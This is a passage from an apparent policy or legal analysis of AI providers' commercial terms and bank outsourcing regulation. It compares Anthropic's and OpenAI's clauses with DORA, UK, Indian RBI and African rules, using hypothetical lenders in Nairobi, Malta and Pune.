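Both companies notify customers of new subprocessors, the subcontractors that handle personal data. OpenAI may announce them in a blog post and emails only customers who subscribe. Its customers then have 30 days to object. If the customer and OpenAI reach no solution within another 30 days, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period. Anthropic promises "reasonable notice" in its *Data Processing Addendum* before a new subcontractor gets access, and customers may object on reasonable privacy or security grounds. For a small customer, the right to object is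 mostly a way to leave with less dispute, since a provider is unlikely to drop a data centre company over one clinic's objection.

Deprecation affects customers more often. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Another version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promises at least six months' notice, qualified by a footnote, and guarantees the model until a date set at launch, at least a year ahead. A customer planning a migration would want to know which promise covers its model, because 60 days, unlike six months, may be too short for a proper trial of the replacement.

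Even the shorter promise may not be a contractual right. The Commercial Terms list several documents as part of the contract, such as the usage policy and the price list, but not the deprecation page. A customer could argue that it relied on the page, but Anthropic could reply that the contract allows it to end the whole service on 30 days' notice, half of what it promises on the page for a single model.

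According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, so customers have so far needed such notice about once a year. Anthropic explains in its deprecation commitments that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which leaves open the possibility of bringing an old model back, but a lender cannot use a model while its weights are only in storage.

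Customers who buy through a reseller have to check whose schedule for retiring models applies. Anthropic warns users of cloud platforms not to rely on its emails for retirement dates. DigitalOcean, a US cloud company that resells models, has its own notice periods but may adjust them for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to fit those companies' schedules.

### Special terms for financial customers

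The *DORA Addendum* from DeepL, a German company that sells AI translation, adds the clauses that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires in financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. It forms a single contract with DeepL's main agreement and its data processing terms, which cover audit rights. The addendum is for customers that have to comply with DORA. A Nairobi lender not subject to DORA could ask for the same terms, but could not argue that the regulation requires them.

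DeepL is one European company with many European customers, so its terms are weak evidence of how a US model maker would respond. They fit the view that public law produces strong clauses that stay within the regulated sector, because DeepL put the clauses in an addendum for financial firms rather than in the main agreement for all customers.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on ChatGPT for Financial Services, a product for the finance industry. The section warns that the data and answers may be inaccurate or out of date, and it leaves customers responsible for their decisions. It also refers them to separate terms on matters such as the use of data from OpenAI's partners. It grants no right to inspect, no extended notice period and no help with exit, so a bank that wants these would still have to negotiate them.

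Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no section for financial customers. They allow amendments that both parties sign, so a bank can obtain better terms if it persuades Anthropic to negotiate. That may be difficult for a customer spending $60,000 a year.

### A Nairobi lender loses service for 18 days

Suppose a lender in Nairobi pays Anthropic that amount, under the standard terms, for a model that reads payslips and answers borrowers' questions. One morning the service stops, and it stays off for 18 days. The lender saves about $3,000 in fees. It spends $45,000 on overtime for staff who process applications by hand and $25,000 on a substitute model. It also loses $110,000 in income from loans it could not make. The total loss is $180,000. (All the losses here are invented, as are the legal costs and chances of winning below.)

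Clause L.3 excludes lost income and the cost of the substitute, which make up most of the loss, before the cap applies. If the arbitrator accepts the overtime as a direct loss, the recoverable loss is $45,000, which is below the $60,000 cap. A claim is worth that amount times the chance of winning, and arbitration abroad again costs $80,000.

| Why the service stopped | Chance of winning | Most the lender could recover | Value of the claim |
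|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended it on a ground in clause I.3, such as a US government order | Close to 0 | $0 | $0 |
| The service broke down | Close to 0 | $45,000 | Close to $0 |
| Anthropic closed the account without notice and without a valid ground | 60 percent | $45,000 | $27,000 |

None of these claims is worth $80,000. The lender would lose money on the third even if the arbitrator struck out every exclusion and awarded the full cap.

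The third claim may have some value as a threat. By Bebchuk's argument about costs that come in stages, Anthropic might settle for about $27,000, since the last stage would cost the lender only $20,000. The threat fails if Anthropic can show a valid ground for suspension, and clause I.3 provides many.

Timing is also a problem. Even if the lender sends its formal complaint on the first day, it cannot start arbitration until 27 days after the service returns. The contract allows either side to seek a court order sooner, and the lender mainly wants an order restoring access. But it would have to ask a court in California, using local lawyers, while its own staff typed in payslips.

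The same lender might do better under OpenAI's 2025 text. Suppose OpenAI suspends the lender by mistake, in breach of the agreement. OpenAI's exclusions do not specifically mention the cost of a substitute, so the lender could claim $70,000, which the cap reduces to $60,000. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the claim has an expected value of $36,000. The arbitration can take place in writing or by video, and if this lowers the lender's costs to $30,000, the claim is worth bringing.

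OpenAI's 2025 terms ban class actions and the merging of separate arbitrations, so three lenders could not combine their cases as they might in an ordinary court. An exception applies when at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers bring similar disputes within 90 days. The arbitration company then handles the disputes in batches, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If 25 lenders managed to find one another and shared costs of $200,000, each would pay $8,000 to pursue a claim worth $36,000.

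If a US government order had caused the 18 days, none of this would help, because OpenAI's agreement excuses both sides from liability for failures that result from "governmental action" beyond their control.

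## Bank outsourcing rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European financial regulators have little direct authority over a software company in California, but they license and supervise banks, so they tell the banks which clauses a contract must contain. They rely on the banks' combined bargaining power. A supplier that refuses to give one bank an audit clause risks losing only that account, but if every bank in Europe has to insist on the clause, the supplier must accept it or stop selling to the sector.

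Leaving the banking sector would now be expensive for an AI company. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks, the large ones that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

### From guidelines to a regulation

In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing. It asked banks to secure rights of access and audit, and to plan their exit, whenever a supplier took over a critical or important function. The guidelines were weaker than law because a national supervisor could decline to follow them if it explained why, and banks only had to make every effort to comply.

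For technology suppliers, the EU then turned these expectations into binding law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has applied directly in every member state since January 2025. It covers insurers, investment firms and payment companies as well as banks. According to its preamble, the EU has about 22,000 financial firms. The EBA still writes guidelines, and Hodge (2026), in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, reported on a new set meant to help large banks cope when an important IT provider has an outage or another supplier cannot continue a critical service.

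The United Kingdom left the EU before DORA existed. In a supervisory statement that took effect in March 2022, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, asks for similar contract clauses.

### What a contract must contain

DORA applies to digital and data services that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted AI model fits that description. Article 30 lists the clauses that every contract for these services needs, and further clauses for services that support a "critical or important" function.

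| Subject | Every contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The supplier cooperates with the bank's regulators | The bank, an auditor it appoints and the regulator have unrestricted rights to inspect |
| Notice | The supplier gives advance warning before it moves the service or the data to another region or country | The supplier observes notice periods and reports anything that might materially affect the agreed service levels |
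| Quality | The contract describes the service levels | The contract sets precise targets, so that the bank can monitor them and have failures corrected |
| Incidents | The supplier helps at no extra cost, or at a price fixed beforehand | The supplier tests its continuity plans and cooperates when the bank hires hackers to test its defences |
| Leaving | The bank has termination rights and gets its data back in an accessible format | The supplier keeps the service running for a transition period while the bank moves |

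A small bank in Malta that wants a model only to tidy up meeting minutes still can't rely on Anthropic's Commercial Terms alone, because they don't cover everything in the middle column. It would need a supplement like DeepL's DORA addendum. The rule on locations may also raise its bill, because the bank must either name in its contract every region that AWS's global routing might use or give up the discount.

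For critical functions, the audit clause is much stronger than anything in the two model makers' published terms. Article 30 requires "unrestricted" rights and bars other contract terms or policies that would impede them. But DORA does not make the supplier pay for the inspection. The bank must also check that its auditors have the skills to examine a technically complex service, and auditors who can examine a frontier model are presumably few and expensive.

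Suppliers can soften the clause because the two sides may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. Many customers share the servers that run a hosted model, so a supplier can nearly always raise this objection and offer an assurance report instead. A microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, may agree to leave inspections to an auditor chosen by the supplier.

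The usefulness of the notice clause depends on what the agreed service levels measure. If they cover only uptime and speed, a new filter that makes the model refuse valid card disputes does not affect them, and the provider does not have to report it. A cap on the error rate, like the 5 percent clause suggested earlier, would close this gap. DORA requires precise targets, which gives the bank a good argument for such a cap, although Article 30 does not mention error rates or model versions.

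Article 28 requires that the bank be able to terminate in four situations:

- the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract;
- the bank finds circumstances, including material changes to the arrangement, that could alter how the service performs;
- the supplier shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks;
- the contract prevents the regulator from supervising the bank effectively.

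A bank could use the second ground if a model update made answers noticeably worse. For critical functions, Article 28 also requires the bank to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them and test the plan, so that it could leave without disrupting its business. This requirement may be the most valuable part of the law for a customer of a foreign model, because a tested substitute remains useful even after an order from the provider's home state.

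Neither article sets a minimum liability cap or a convenient place to sue, so a small bank's claim for damages may still cost more to pursue than it brings in. The bank has to rely mainly on its supervisor, which can insist that the bank renegotiate or leave the contract.

### Which uses of a model are critical

Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with its licence and other financial rules. The test applies to the work the model does, so a bank can use the same model for both critical and non-critical functions. Tidying up meeting minutes is clearly not critical, while screening payments for fraud very probably is, because a failure could stop payments or let fraudulent ones through. An assistant that handles card disputes is harder to classify,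 but the bank could reasonably argue that it is not critical if staff could take over by phone for a week.

The bank itself decides, before it signs, whether a contract supports a critical function. It has a reason to decide that the contract does not, since it then has fewer clauses to negotiate. Its supervisor has some means of catching a wrong classification, because the bank must keep a register of all its technology contracts, marking those that support critical functions, and must tell the supervisor about planned contracts of that kind.

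Banks also expand their use of a model over time. A model that drafts replies to customers this year may be issuing refunds next year. If the function becomes critical, the bank has to inform its supervisor, and the contract needs the stronger clauses. The bank then has to negotiate those clauses from the weak position that Williamson described.

If a bank buys a model through a reseller, its audit clause may not reach the company that runs the model. DORA requires banks to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop them from monitoring the service. The EU had planned to add a further requirement to monitor the chain in a detailed technical standard, but left it out on technical legislative grounds, according to a contributor to *Cyber resilience first lessons from DORA* (2025), published by Eurofi, a think tank on financial regulation. The contributor rightly adds that effective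 oversight of the chain remains important, but without the explicit requirement, a bank has less to cite when a supplier resists.

### Arguments that continue after the law

*Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights*, a 2025 article on the trade site Risk.net, quotes the head of cyber and technology risk at a global bank, who said DORA was "slightly too early for its time". The law already required firms to look harder at critical suppliers, but the EU had not yet named those suppliers.

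One unnamed banker is weak evidence, but the ECB has seen a related problem. In *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, Anneli Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, writes that some banks are behind in renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for continuity. She promises on-site checks. The delay could mean that suppliers are resisting or that the banks are slow. The banks are also becoming more dependent on these suppliers. Cloud services rose from around 4 percent of their IT budgets in 2021 to 17 percent in 2025.

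Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, a briefing from a law firm that has acted for service providers, tells AI companies to expect detailed questions about their models' limitations and failure modes. It also advises them to hold banks to the principle of proportionality, under which the rules demand less of firms that are small or carry little risk. The principle is meant to spare small firms unnecessary work, but an AI company could use it in negotiations to argue that a small bank doesn't need a full inspection right.

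### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also allows regulators to deal with the most important suppliers themselves. Three EU agencies, the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, can designate a supplier as a critical third party. They begin with the contract registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). (ESMA is the securities authority.)

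They then consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt finance, how important the dependent firms are, how far those firms' critical functions rely on the supplier, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance through subcontracting counts, so banks' use of Claude through a cloud company could still count towards Anthropic being designated critical. A supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment. A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities must decide within six months.

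One of the three agencies becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including to the supplier's contract terms. If a supplier withholds documents or obstructs an inspection for at least 30 days, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A supplier with annual revenue of $36.5 billion would pay up to $1 million a day, or about $182 million over six months, which is half a percent of its annual revenue.

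The daily penalty does not apply when a supplier rejects a recommendation. The supplier must give its reasons, according to *DORA*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The authorities can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This last measure would also harm a bank that has no substitute ready.

The subsidiary requirement also binds customers, because financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation. This gives the authorities a local company to question, but the engineers and the model's weights can stay outside the EU.

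The overseer needs the supplier's consent to inspect premises outside the EU. It must also notify the relevant foreign authority, which can block the inspection by objecting. A US regulator could therefore keep European inspectors out of an American data centre, and the overseer would have to rely on whatever documents it had. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers doubt how much control the regulators will gain over US cloud companies, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

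### The companies on the lists

On 18 November 2025 the European authorities named 19 critical suppliers. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA*. Google develops frontier models and sells them through its cloud business, but the list contains no specialist AI developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI are not on it.

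In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The regulators oversee only specific systemic services that these companies provide, and the government expects the list to stay short. British banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

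For now, regulators can oversee Claude or GPT models under these regimes only through the cloud providers that sell them. That oversight covers more on Bedrock, where AWS runs Claude, than on Foundry, where Anthropic runs it. Morgan Lewis suggests that regulators could look more closely at companies such as Anthropic by examining how designated suppliers subcontract. They would still see little of how Anthropic tests a new version or decides on a filter.

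At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. But the officials announced no designation, and Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable. Steven Maijoor, the head of supervision at the Dutch central bank, had already spoken of urgency a year earlier. He argued in Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) that using AI more means relying more on companies outside Europe.

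A company may have commercial reasons to want designation and the oversight that comes with it. A speaker from a major cloud company, quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), called direct oversight an opportunity to strengthen trust. Morgan Lewis expects that designated suppliers may also argue that the regulators' checks should partly reassure their customers. An AI developer could then answer hundreds of audit requests by citing its overseer's checks. This would help small banks that could never afford their own audits, provided the overseer examined the right things, but large banks with their own auditors might lose some of their access.

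### The July 2026 statement on frontier AI

The three European Supervisory Authorities have also issued guidance that mentions frontier models by name. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), published on 31 July, is mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' systems. It encourages financial firms to keep an inventory of their technology, including AI components, to patch it faster and to monitor it continuously. The suggested measures are examples and add no new requirements. Goodwin points out that the statement is addressed to financial firms and creates no new legal duties for AI providers.

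Parts of it are relevant to a bank that buys a model. Banks should review their risk limits to account for their own use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. They should also assess and enforce security standards across their whole supply chain, which gives a bank another reason to question its AI supplier.

The authorities have begun to include AI-related risks in their methods for examining critical suppliers, and will continue this work through 2027. Their examiners could therefore ask AWS how it protects the models on Bedrock. But the statement does not cover unannounced changes to a model's behaviour, so a bank worried about a new filter still depends on its contract.

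### What model makers must tell companies that build on their models

The EU's AI Act binds the model's provider directly, and it protects customers in every sector. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write and update documentation for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations, and cover details such as permitted uses, the release date, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider may withhold trade secrets.

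A Maltese bank that builds its own assistant on Claude is entitled to this documentation. If its staff only use a finished chatbot, the bank depends on what the seller passes on.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duty took effect. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission was by then adding 38 people to its AI Office. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has revised some of the Act's other deadlines, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

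A small customer can use these rules without spending much. It can read the documentation, and McNeil reports that the Commission has opened a channel through which users can confidentially report illegal conduct. Using that channel is much easier than starting an arbitration.

But the Act gives customers no right to inspect the provider. The duty to keep documentation current does not require a provider to warn customers in advance, since it could change a model and update the documentation on the same day. The makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the authorities, but banks may not be told about them.

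### What Malta gains from membership

A Maltese bank can cite the same Article 30 as a German one, even though Malta has little more than half a million people and a US model maker would hardly notice losing its banks. A provider that wants German banks as customers must draft the clauses anyway and can offer them in Malta at almost no extra cost. Using the audit right may still cost a Maltese bank more than it can afford, but the bank does not need bargaining power of its own to obtain the right.

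Malta also has a say in overseeing suppliers. Each member state sends one senior representative to the Oversight Forum, which recommends designations and which the lead overseer must consult before using its powers. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) does not have to assess Amazon on its own. When the European authorities named the 19 critical suppliers, the MFSA's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) relayed their announcement six days later in nearly the same words. A regulator of that size outside the EU would have to collect the contract data, judge the risks and persuade Amazon to cooperate without that help.

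In return, Malta gives up some freedom. Once the lead overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a supplier, a national regulator can take measures concerning that supplier only with the overseer's agreement. The criteria favour suppliers on which large firms depend, so a software company that was important only to Maltese banks would be unlikely to qualify. DORA also excludes suppliers that serve only one country's purely domestic firms.

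The paperwork can also be difficult for small firms. Santa Purgaile, deputy governor of the Bank of Latvia, writes in the same Eurofi magazine as Tuominen that Latvia's larger banks already knew most of the requirements, but firms outside banking had much more trouble keeping registers of their contracts and mapping the systems they depended on. She also worries that reliance on suppliers outside the EU exposes financial firms to weaknesses they cannot fully control.

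EU membership helps customers less outside finance. A hospital in Valletta that spends as much on a model as a nearby bank can't use DORA. It can ask for documentation under the AI Act if it builds its own system, and it can rely on European data protection law, but it must negotiate for a transition period or a wider inspection right. This difference supports the view that weak buyers get such clauses mainly through public law. EU membership would not have protected the hospital or the bank from the US directive of June 2026.

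## Bank outsourcing rules in smaller and lower-income countries

A country outside the EU has to write its own rules for bank contracts, and its supervisor has to get suppliers to accept them without the backing of a 27-member bloc. India's rules are among the most detailed. India is a lower-middle-income country but a very large market, so a supplier loses more by refusing Indian banks than by refusing Kenyan or Rwandan ones. A rule that fails in India because of how hosted models work would very probably fail in a smaller country too, but a smaller country can't count on repeating a success that depended on India's size.

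### What Indian banks must put in their contracts

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and bank supervisor, has had guidelines on outsourced financial services since 2006. It published draft rules for technology suppliers in June 2022, before the EU adopted DORA, so the Indian rules are not simply a copy of the European ones. The final version, the *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023), gave banks up to three years to make existing contracts comply.

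In November 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) replaced its earlier outsourcing rules for commercial banks with a single set of directions. It kept the old deadline of 10 April 2026, and every contract within the scope of the IT rules has had to comply since then. The directions have one chapter on financial services, such as processing loan applications, and another on IT services, where a hosted model fits more naturally. They do not apply to some smaller types of bank, such as payments banks and regional rural banks.

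| Subject | What the directions require | Difficulty with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The bank can audit the provider and its subcontractors | Anthropic's standard terms have no audit clause, and OpenAI's depends on data protection law |
| Regulator's access | The RBI can inspect the provider and its subcontractors, including abroad | The right comes from a contract that the RBI has not signed |
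| Incident notice | The bank reports cyber incidents to the RBI within six hours of the provider detecting them | The provider can use up most of the six hours |
| Exit | The bank has a plan, and the provider helps it move | The bank's instructions and tests may not suit another model |
| Data location | Data stays in India where other rules require it | AWS stores Fable prompts wherever it ran the request |
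| Prior approval | Banks need no RBI approval to outsource financial services, at home or abroad | The bank has to judge a foreign provider by itself |

The RBI added principles for AI models in 2026, in separate guidance.

### Whether a hosted model counts as outsourcing

If a bank in Pune built the same card-dispute assistant as the bank in Cape Town, also using Claude through Bedrock, it would first have to decide whether the IT chapter applies.

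The chapter covers only material outsourcing. A service is material if its failure could significantly affect the bank's operations, or if the theft of customer information could materially affect customers. The second test makes the Indian definition wider than DORA's in one respect. The assistant could well be material under that test because it sends customers' payment records to an outside company, even if staff could handle disputes by phone for a week without it.

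It is harder to tell whether the bank is outsourcing an IT service or subscribing to software. The directions cover cloud computing services, including software that runs on a supplier's cloud. But they exempt software that a bank acquires "on a licence or subscription basis", along with the vendor's upgrades. Their examples of exempt software include core banking systems, which keep the accounts, so software can be exempt even if the bank could not operate without it.

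AWS runs Claude on its own machines and the Pune bank never receives a copy, so "cloud service" seems the better description. But a bank that wanted to avoid a difficult negotiation could make a reasonable case for "subscription".

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), which proposed a framework for AI in finance, addressed a similar question. According to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, the committee concluded that using another company's model inside a bank's own systems is not in itself outsourcing. The outsourcing rules do apply if a bank outsources a service and the supplier uses AI to provide it. On that reading, the rules would not cover the Pune bank's in-house assistant, but they would cover a call-centre company that answered the same customers with the same model.

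The committee was discussing the older guidelines on financial services and reported three months before the new directions, so its view does not settle how the IT chapter applies to Bedrock. The RBI could settle this, because its interpretation is final and binding under the directions.

### Audits, subcontractors and the six-hour clock

If the directions apply, the Pune bank must obtain a contractual right to audit and ensure that regular audits happen. The audits must assess the provider's performance, risk management and legal compliance, whereas OpenAI's audit clause covers only the handling of personal data. The contract must also set service quality criteria, and the bank could use that requirement to ask for a cap on the error rate.

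The Reserve Bank of India allows two cheaper ways to carry out the audits. Banks that share a supplier can audit it jointly, or a bank can rely on internationally recognised certificates if its risk assessment supports this. Either way, each bank remains responsible for ensuring that the supplier's controls work. Joint audits are harder under OpenAI's standard terms, because the banks would need the company's consent to share the results.

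A bank that relies on certificates still needs an audit clause. The Pune bank might rely on a SOC 2 report every year and never inspect the provider, but its contract must still give it the right to inspect. A provider could therefore agree to the clause and expect few inspections.

The rule on subcontractors is harder for a provider to accept, because the contract must require the bank's consent before the provider uses a subcontractor for any part of the service. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers object to new subcontractors that handle personal data, which is weaker than a right to refuse them. The model makers have a reasonable case, since a company with thousands of customers can't let each of them veto a new data centre.

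The provider must tell the bank about cyber incidents "without undue delay", so that the bank can report them to the RBI within six hours of the provider detecting them. If AWS detected an intrusion at 2 a.m. and emailed the bank at 7.30, the bank would have half an hour to understand the problem and report it. The bank therefore needs its contract to set a much shorter deadline for the provider, perhaps two hours, and needs staff on duty at all hours to read the notice.

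A change in the model's behaviour is usually not a cyber incident, so the six-hour rule would not have helped with a fault like those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The contract must list the kinds of serious event the provider has to report. The directions give data breaches and loss of service as examples, and the bank could ask to include new model versions and filters in the list.

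### Exit plans and data kept in India

The bank must plan for several ways the contract might end, including the provider's withdrawal. It must identify an alternative, which can be another supplier or its own staff. For cloud services, the bank and the provider must also agree on how quickly and in what form the provider will return data, and who pays if the transition goes wrong. The provider may not delete or alter data during the transition unless the bank or regulator tells it to.

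A plan does not have to replace everything the foreign model did. In The Straits Times, Lee suggests using a smaller local or open model for routine questions, a frontier model for complex ones and people for sensitive decisions. If the frontier model became unavailable, such a service might slow down or lose some features, but it would keep running. The Pune bank could apply this to card disputes by having a local model collect the details and sending unusual cases to staff.

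If existing regulation requires data to be stored only in India, the directions require the contract to provide for that. The bank therefore has to check which records in a prompt fall under such a requirement. If any do, the 30-day storage of Fable prompts is a problem, and the bank would have to keep both the processing and the stored text in India, remove the restricted records from the prompt, or choose another model.

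If the RBI regarded the arrangement as an outsourced financial service, further limits would apply. The bank could not outsource the decision to grant a loan, although a model could presumably still help staff prepare the file. The bank would have to keep original records in India and ensure that a foreign regulator did not gain access to data about its Indian business merely because the data were processed in the regulator's country.

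The last requirement does little to limit the US government's power over AWS and Anthropic, because that power comes from authority over the companies themselves and would remain even if every server were in Mumbai. However, the directions require banks to monitor government policy in the provider's home country and have contingency plans. A bank that took these rules seriously would have had a substitute ready when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

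### If the provider refuses

The directions apply only to commercial banks. One paragraph states that a provider "shall be legally obliged" to cooperate in a transition, but in practice this obligation has to come from the contract. If Anthropic refused to include the clause, it would lose a sale but would not break the directions. A bank that signed without the clause would break them and have to answer to its supervisor.

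Foreign banks with branches in India may depart from a particular IT provision if the Reserve Bank of India examines and accepts their reasons, an approach known as "comply or explain". The directions offer Indian banks no such option. A global bank's Mumbai branch could therefore explain that its head office had negotiated different audit terms with a model provider, while an Indian bank in Pune with much less bargaining power would need the exact clauses.

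The RBI's right to inspect a foreign provider also depends on the contract. The bank must ensure that both it and the RBI can inspect the provider. If a provider in San Francisco refused to admit the RBI's inspectors, the bank could sue or terminate the contract. The RBI's directions do not let it fine the provider, whereas the EU's DORA allows daily penalties against designated suppliers that obstruct an inspection. The directions also do not require the RBI to publish its inspections or the refusals that banks report.

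The financial services chapter gives banks one way to put pressure on suppliers. A bank that terminates a supplier's contract must give its reasons to the Indian Banks' Association, which can keep a caution list and share it among banks. This is close to the discipline by reputation that Williamson described, and it costs a small bank almost nothing. But the IT chapter has no equivalent, and a provider that refuses to sign would not be put on the list, because the bank would have no contract to terminate.

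### Guidance for AI models

In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published a draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). The draft covered every model a firm uses, whether built or bought, which avoids the question of whether a hosted model is outsourcing. Its definition of a model was broad enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan rates. It also covered many firms outside the 2025 directions, including rural cooperative banks and non-bank lenders. DSCI (2026), an Indian data security body, described the draft as the first comprehensive framework for managing the risks of financial firms' models, including AI.

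Under the draft, a contract for an outside model should provide:

- enough technical documentation for the firm to understand and validate the model;
- audit rights for the firm and its supervisor, which outside experts may exercise for them;
- arrangements for continuity and exit.

The firm should do its own validation of the model even if the provider supplies a certificate. A cooperative bank with a few IT staff would find this hard. It could test the model's answers to its customers' questions, but it would have little chance of judging a frontier model's design, even with good documents.

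The draft also recognised that a provider's updates can change how a model behaves. It advised firms to assess the effect of any change before making it, and to validate the model again after a material one. A bank can't do this if the provider adds a new filter, for example, without telling it. The draft did not specifically list notice of updates among the contract terms, but a bank could tell a provider that it needs such notice to follow the guidance.

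The draft suggested that a firm limit how it uses a model if the provider won't disclose enough. The Pune bank could then let Claude summarise a dispute but not decide it. This is sensible because the bank can address the problem without giving up the model. It is also easier for the bank to follow than a rule that depends on the provider's consent, because the bank controls its own application.

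The draft used "should" throughout, and the RBI's binding directions prevailed wherever the two conflicted. The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that, under the final guidance, firms should still validate outside models independently, and staff should be able to override or switch off an AI system. The article does not mention the contract terms, so they may have changed since June. The RBI also indicated that further requirements for AI might follow.

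### Readiness in four African countries

Kenya and Nigeria have large financial technology industries but far less bargaining power than India with a US model maker. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how ready organisations in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt are for European AI rules. It mainly covers the Act's effect on firms outside Europe, but much of its analysis concerns what a bank can find out from a supplier.

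The study draws on public documents, including laws, regulators' guidance, national AI strategies and company disclosures. It applies the same business scenarios, such as a bank buying an AI system from a European vendor, to all four countries. Where possible, it checks important findings against a legal source, an independent analysis and evidence of what companies do. The countries were chosen for contrast, and the study does not treat them as representative of Africa.

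The study did not include interviews, confidential contracts or internal compliance records, so it can show which laws a Kenyan bank might rely on, but not whether Kenyan banks have asked for audit rights or what providers replied. It includes a readiness scale from 0 ("unaware") to 4 ("assured") for organisations to assess themselves, but does not report any scores.

| Country | Financial supervisors named in the study | Data protection law | Main difficulty |
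|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Prudential Authority, Financial Sector Conduct Authority | 2013 | Connecting established governance to the classification of AI systems |
| Nigeria | Central Bank of Nigeria | 2023 | Coordinating fast-moving AI policy with the rules for each sector |
| Kenya | Central Bank of Kenya, Capital Markets Authority | 2019 | Turning controls on digital finance into evidence about AI |
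| Egypt | Central Bank of Egypt | 2020 | Coordinating AI strategy, financial rules and cross-border contracts |

Okoro and Radeljić conclude that the usual problem is fragmented rules rather than a lack of them. A bank may assess privacy under one law, operational risk under another and security under a third, with no one responsible for the AI system as a whole. All four countries have data protection laws, so a customer in any of them can at least try to use OpenAI's audit clause, although a general data protection law may not require audits.

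The study also finds that access to evidence matters as much as good policies. A well-governed bank may still know very little about its vendor's model. Local subsidiaries of multinational groups are particularly at risk, because they may have to use a system that head office chose and may not see the vendor's contract or the record of changes. Even if the group has negotiated strong notification rights, the vendor's notice might go to head office in London and not to the subsidiary in Nairobi.

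### The study's contract advice, applied to Nairobi

Okoro and Radeljić recommend contract terms for all three rights. The audit terms include rights to inspection and assurance, and to information about testing, data and known limitations. The notification terms cover model updates, subcontractors and security incidents, and the exit terms provide support with termination and transition. They also recommend that contracts set performance measures, require cooperation with regulators and provide remedies for broken promises.

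This would be a good checklist for the Nairobi lender in the earlier example, which lost service for 18 days. Unlike the Indian directions, it explicitly covers model updates. But a list of better clauses doesn't give Anthropic a reason to negotiate with such a small customer.

The study's advice on what to do after a refusal is more useful. A bank that can't get enough information should record what is missing, seek a contractual remedy, restrict the use of the system, or formally accept the remaining risk. For example, the lender could restrict the model to reading payslips and have staff make the loan decisions. Formally accepting the risk is the weakest option because it leaves the service unchanged, although it forces a named manager to take responsibility.

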